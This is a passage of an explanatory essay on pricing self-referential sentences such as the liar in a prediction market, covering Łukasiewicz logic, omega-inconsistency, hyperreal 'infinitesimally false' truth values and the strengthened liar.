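The liar sentence λ is equivalent to "not T(λ)". If λ costs v, "not T(λ)" is worth 1 − v, so v = 1 − v and v is one half. If λ cost 30 cents instead, a trader could buy a share, exchange it for a share of "not T(λ)" worth 70 cents, and gain 40 cents at once. Trading stops only at a self-consistent price, as with the start-up contract that the exchange settled immediately.

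The correct price for λ is 50 cents. Any price for χ is wrong by at least 50 cents, because χ must eventually be true or false, while λ need not be either. The truth-teller "T(τ)" has the equation v = v, which every price satisfies, as in the market where each share pays its own final price.

On each day the market contains only finitely many sentences, and the value of each depends continuously on the values of the others, so consistent prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. But a full theory of truth has to cover infinitely many sentences at once.

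The sketch also considers a different kind of truth, in which T(φ) is worth whatever price the market eventually settles on for φ. For some sentences, φ and T(φ) would then probably not be equivalent, because no general method can determine a limiting price. The limit of everyone's deliberation might also be wrong.

### Infinitely many sentences

In *Saving Truth from Paradox*, the philosopher Hartry Field called the theory of truth based on Łukasiewicz's logic in some ways the most successful he had considered, as long as it avoids "every" and "some". Restall (1995), in *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic*, had shown that when these words are included, arithmetic itself becomes classical, so its sentences get no intermediate values. Adding a truth predicate for which φ and T(φ) are always equivalent then makes the theory *omega-inconsistent*. This means that, for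 some property, the theory proves that 0 has it, that 1 has it, and so on for each number, but also proves that some number lacks it. The theory doesn't prove a contradiction, but it can hold only if there are non-standard numbers.

The proof uses a sentence R and a series R₁, R₂, R₃, …, where Rₙ joins n copies of R with the strong "and". R is equivalent to "some Rₙ is not true". If R has the value v, each extra copy lowers the value of Rₙ by 1 − v until it reaches 0.

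- If v is 1, every Rₙ also has the value 1. None of them is false to any degree, so R should be 0.
- If v is 0.9, R₁₀ has the value 0, so R should be 1. The same happens for any other v below 1, though it may take more copies.

No value v from 0 to 1 satisfies the condition for R when the series is infinite. If the series stops at R_N, the condition becomes v = N(1 − v), so v = N/(N + 1). With one sentence in the series, R is the liar sentence and costs 50 cents. With nine it costs 90 cents, and with 99 it costs 99 cents. If a market adds one sentence to the series each day, R therefore always has a price. That price approaches a dollar, which is not a consistent value for the whole series.

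*Infinitesimally False* responds by adding truth values from the hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals and infinitely large numbers that obey the same basic laws as ordinary numbers. If N is an infinitely large whole number, v = N/(N + 1) is infinitesimally less than 1, so R is "infinitesimally false". "Every" and "some" then cover N sentences, with "every" taking the smallest value among them and "some" the largest.

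The essay acknowledges that if "every" covers only N things, its proposed theory may have no more than N numbers and so differ from Peano arithmetic. The proposal might also be a series of theories, each able to define truth only for smaller ones, much like Tarski's hierarchy. The essay proves neither that the theory works nor that it fails.

Later work on the same logic gives more reason for doubt. *The liar paradox and fuzzy logic* (Hájek, Paris and Shepherdson, 2000) studied adding such a truth predicate to Peano arithmetic. Smith (2010), in *Curry's paradox, Lukasiewicz, and Field*, thinks their theorem ends any hope of using Łukasiewicz's logic as a general treatment of the paradoxes. *A Note On Hájek, Paris And Shepherdson's Theorem* (2005) proves a version for set theory, where the natural numbers must again include a non-standard one.

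Omega-inconsistency may matter less if truth can change over time. *Development Processes* (2025) discusses FS, a classical theory of truth that is also omega-inconsistent, and builds a process in which the set of true sentences changes from stage to stage. Every stage contains only the ordinary numbers, yet the process as a whole satisfies FS in a sense the paper defines. The daily market is similar in that each day it has ordinary numbers and a consistent price for R, but nobody has proved a corresponding result for it.

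### The strengthened liar

Intermediate truth values can lead to a new paradox. If the only values are 0, one half and 1, the sentence "this sentence is neither true nor half-true" has no consistent value. If one quarter is added as a fourth value, a sentence that also rules out one quarter causes the same problem. Łukasiewicz's full range of values prevents this series of paradoxes. For example, let S be equivalent to "not (S or S)", with the strong "or". Then v = 1 − 2v, so S has the value 1/3. With k copies of S, the value is 1/(k + 1).

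A reader of "Infinitesimally False" pointed out that the sentence "this sentence has truth value 0" would still defeat the theory. If its value is 0, it is completely true, and if its value is anything else, it is completely false, so no value is consistent, even a hyperreal one. The reply in the comments concedes that the logic can express only continuous functions of truth values, and calls this a real compromise, though a smaller one than many other theories require. As k grows, the sentences with k copies get closer to testing for 0 and their own values approach 0, but none of them is an exact test.

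Logical induction also relies on continuity, but it restricts the traders, not the sentences, so the market can price χ even though χ contains a sharp comparison with 50 cents. The market with a truth predicate must also restrict its contracts to exclude the immediately settled contract that pays a dollar only when its own price is below 50 cents.
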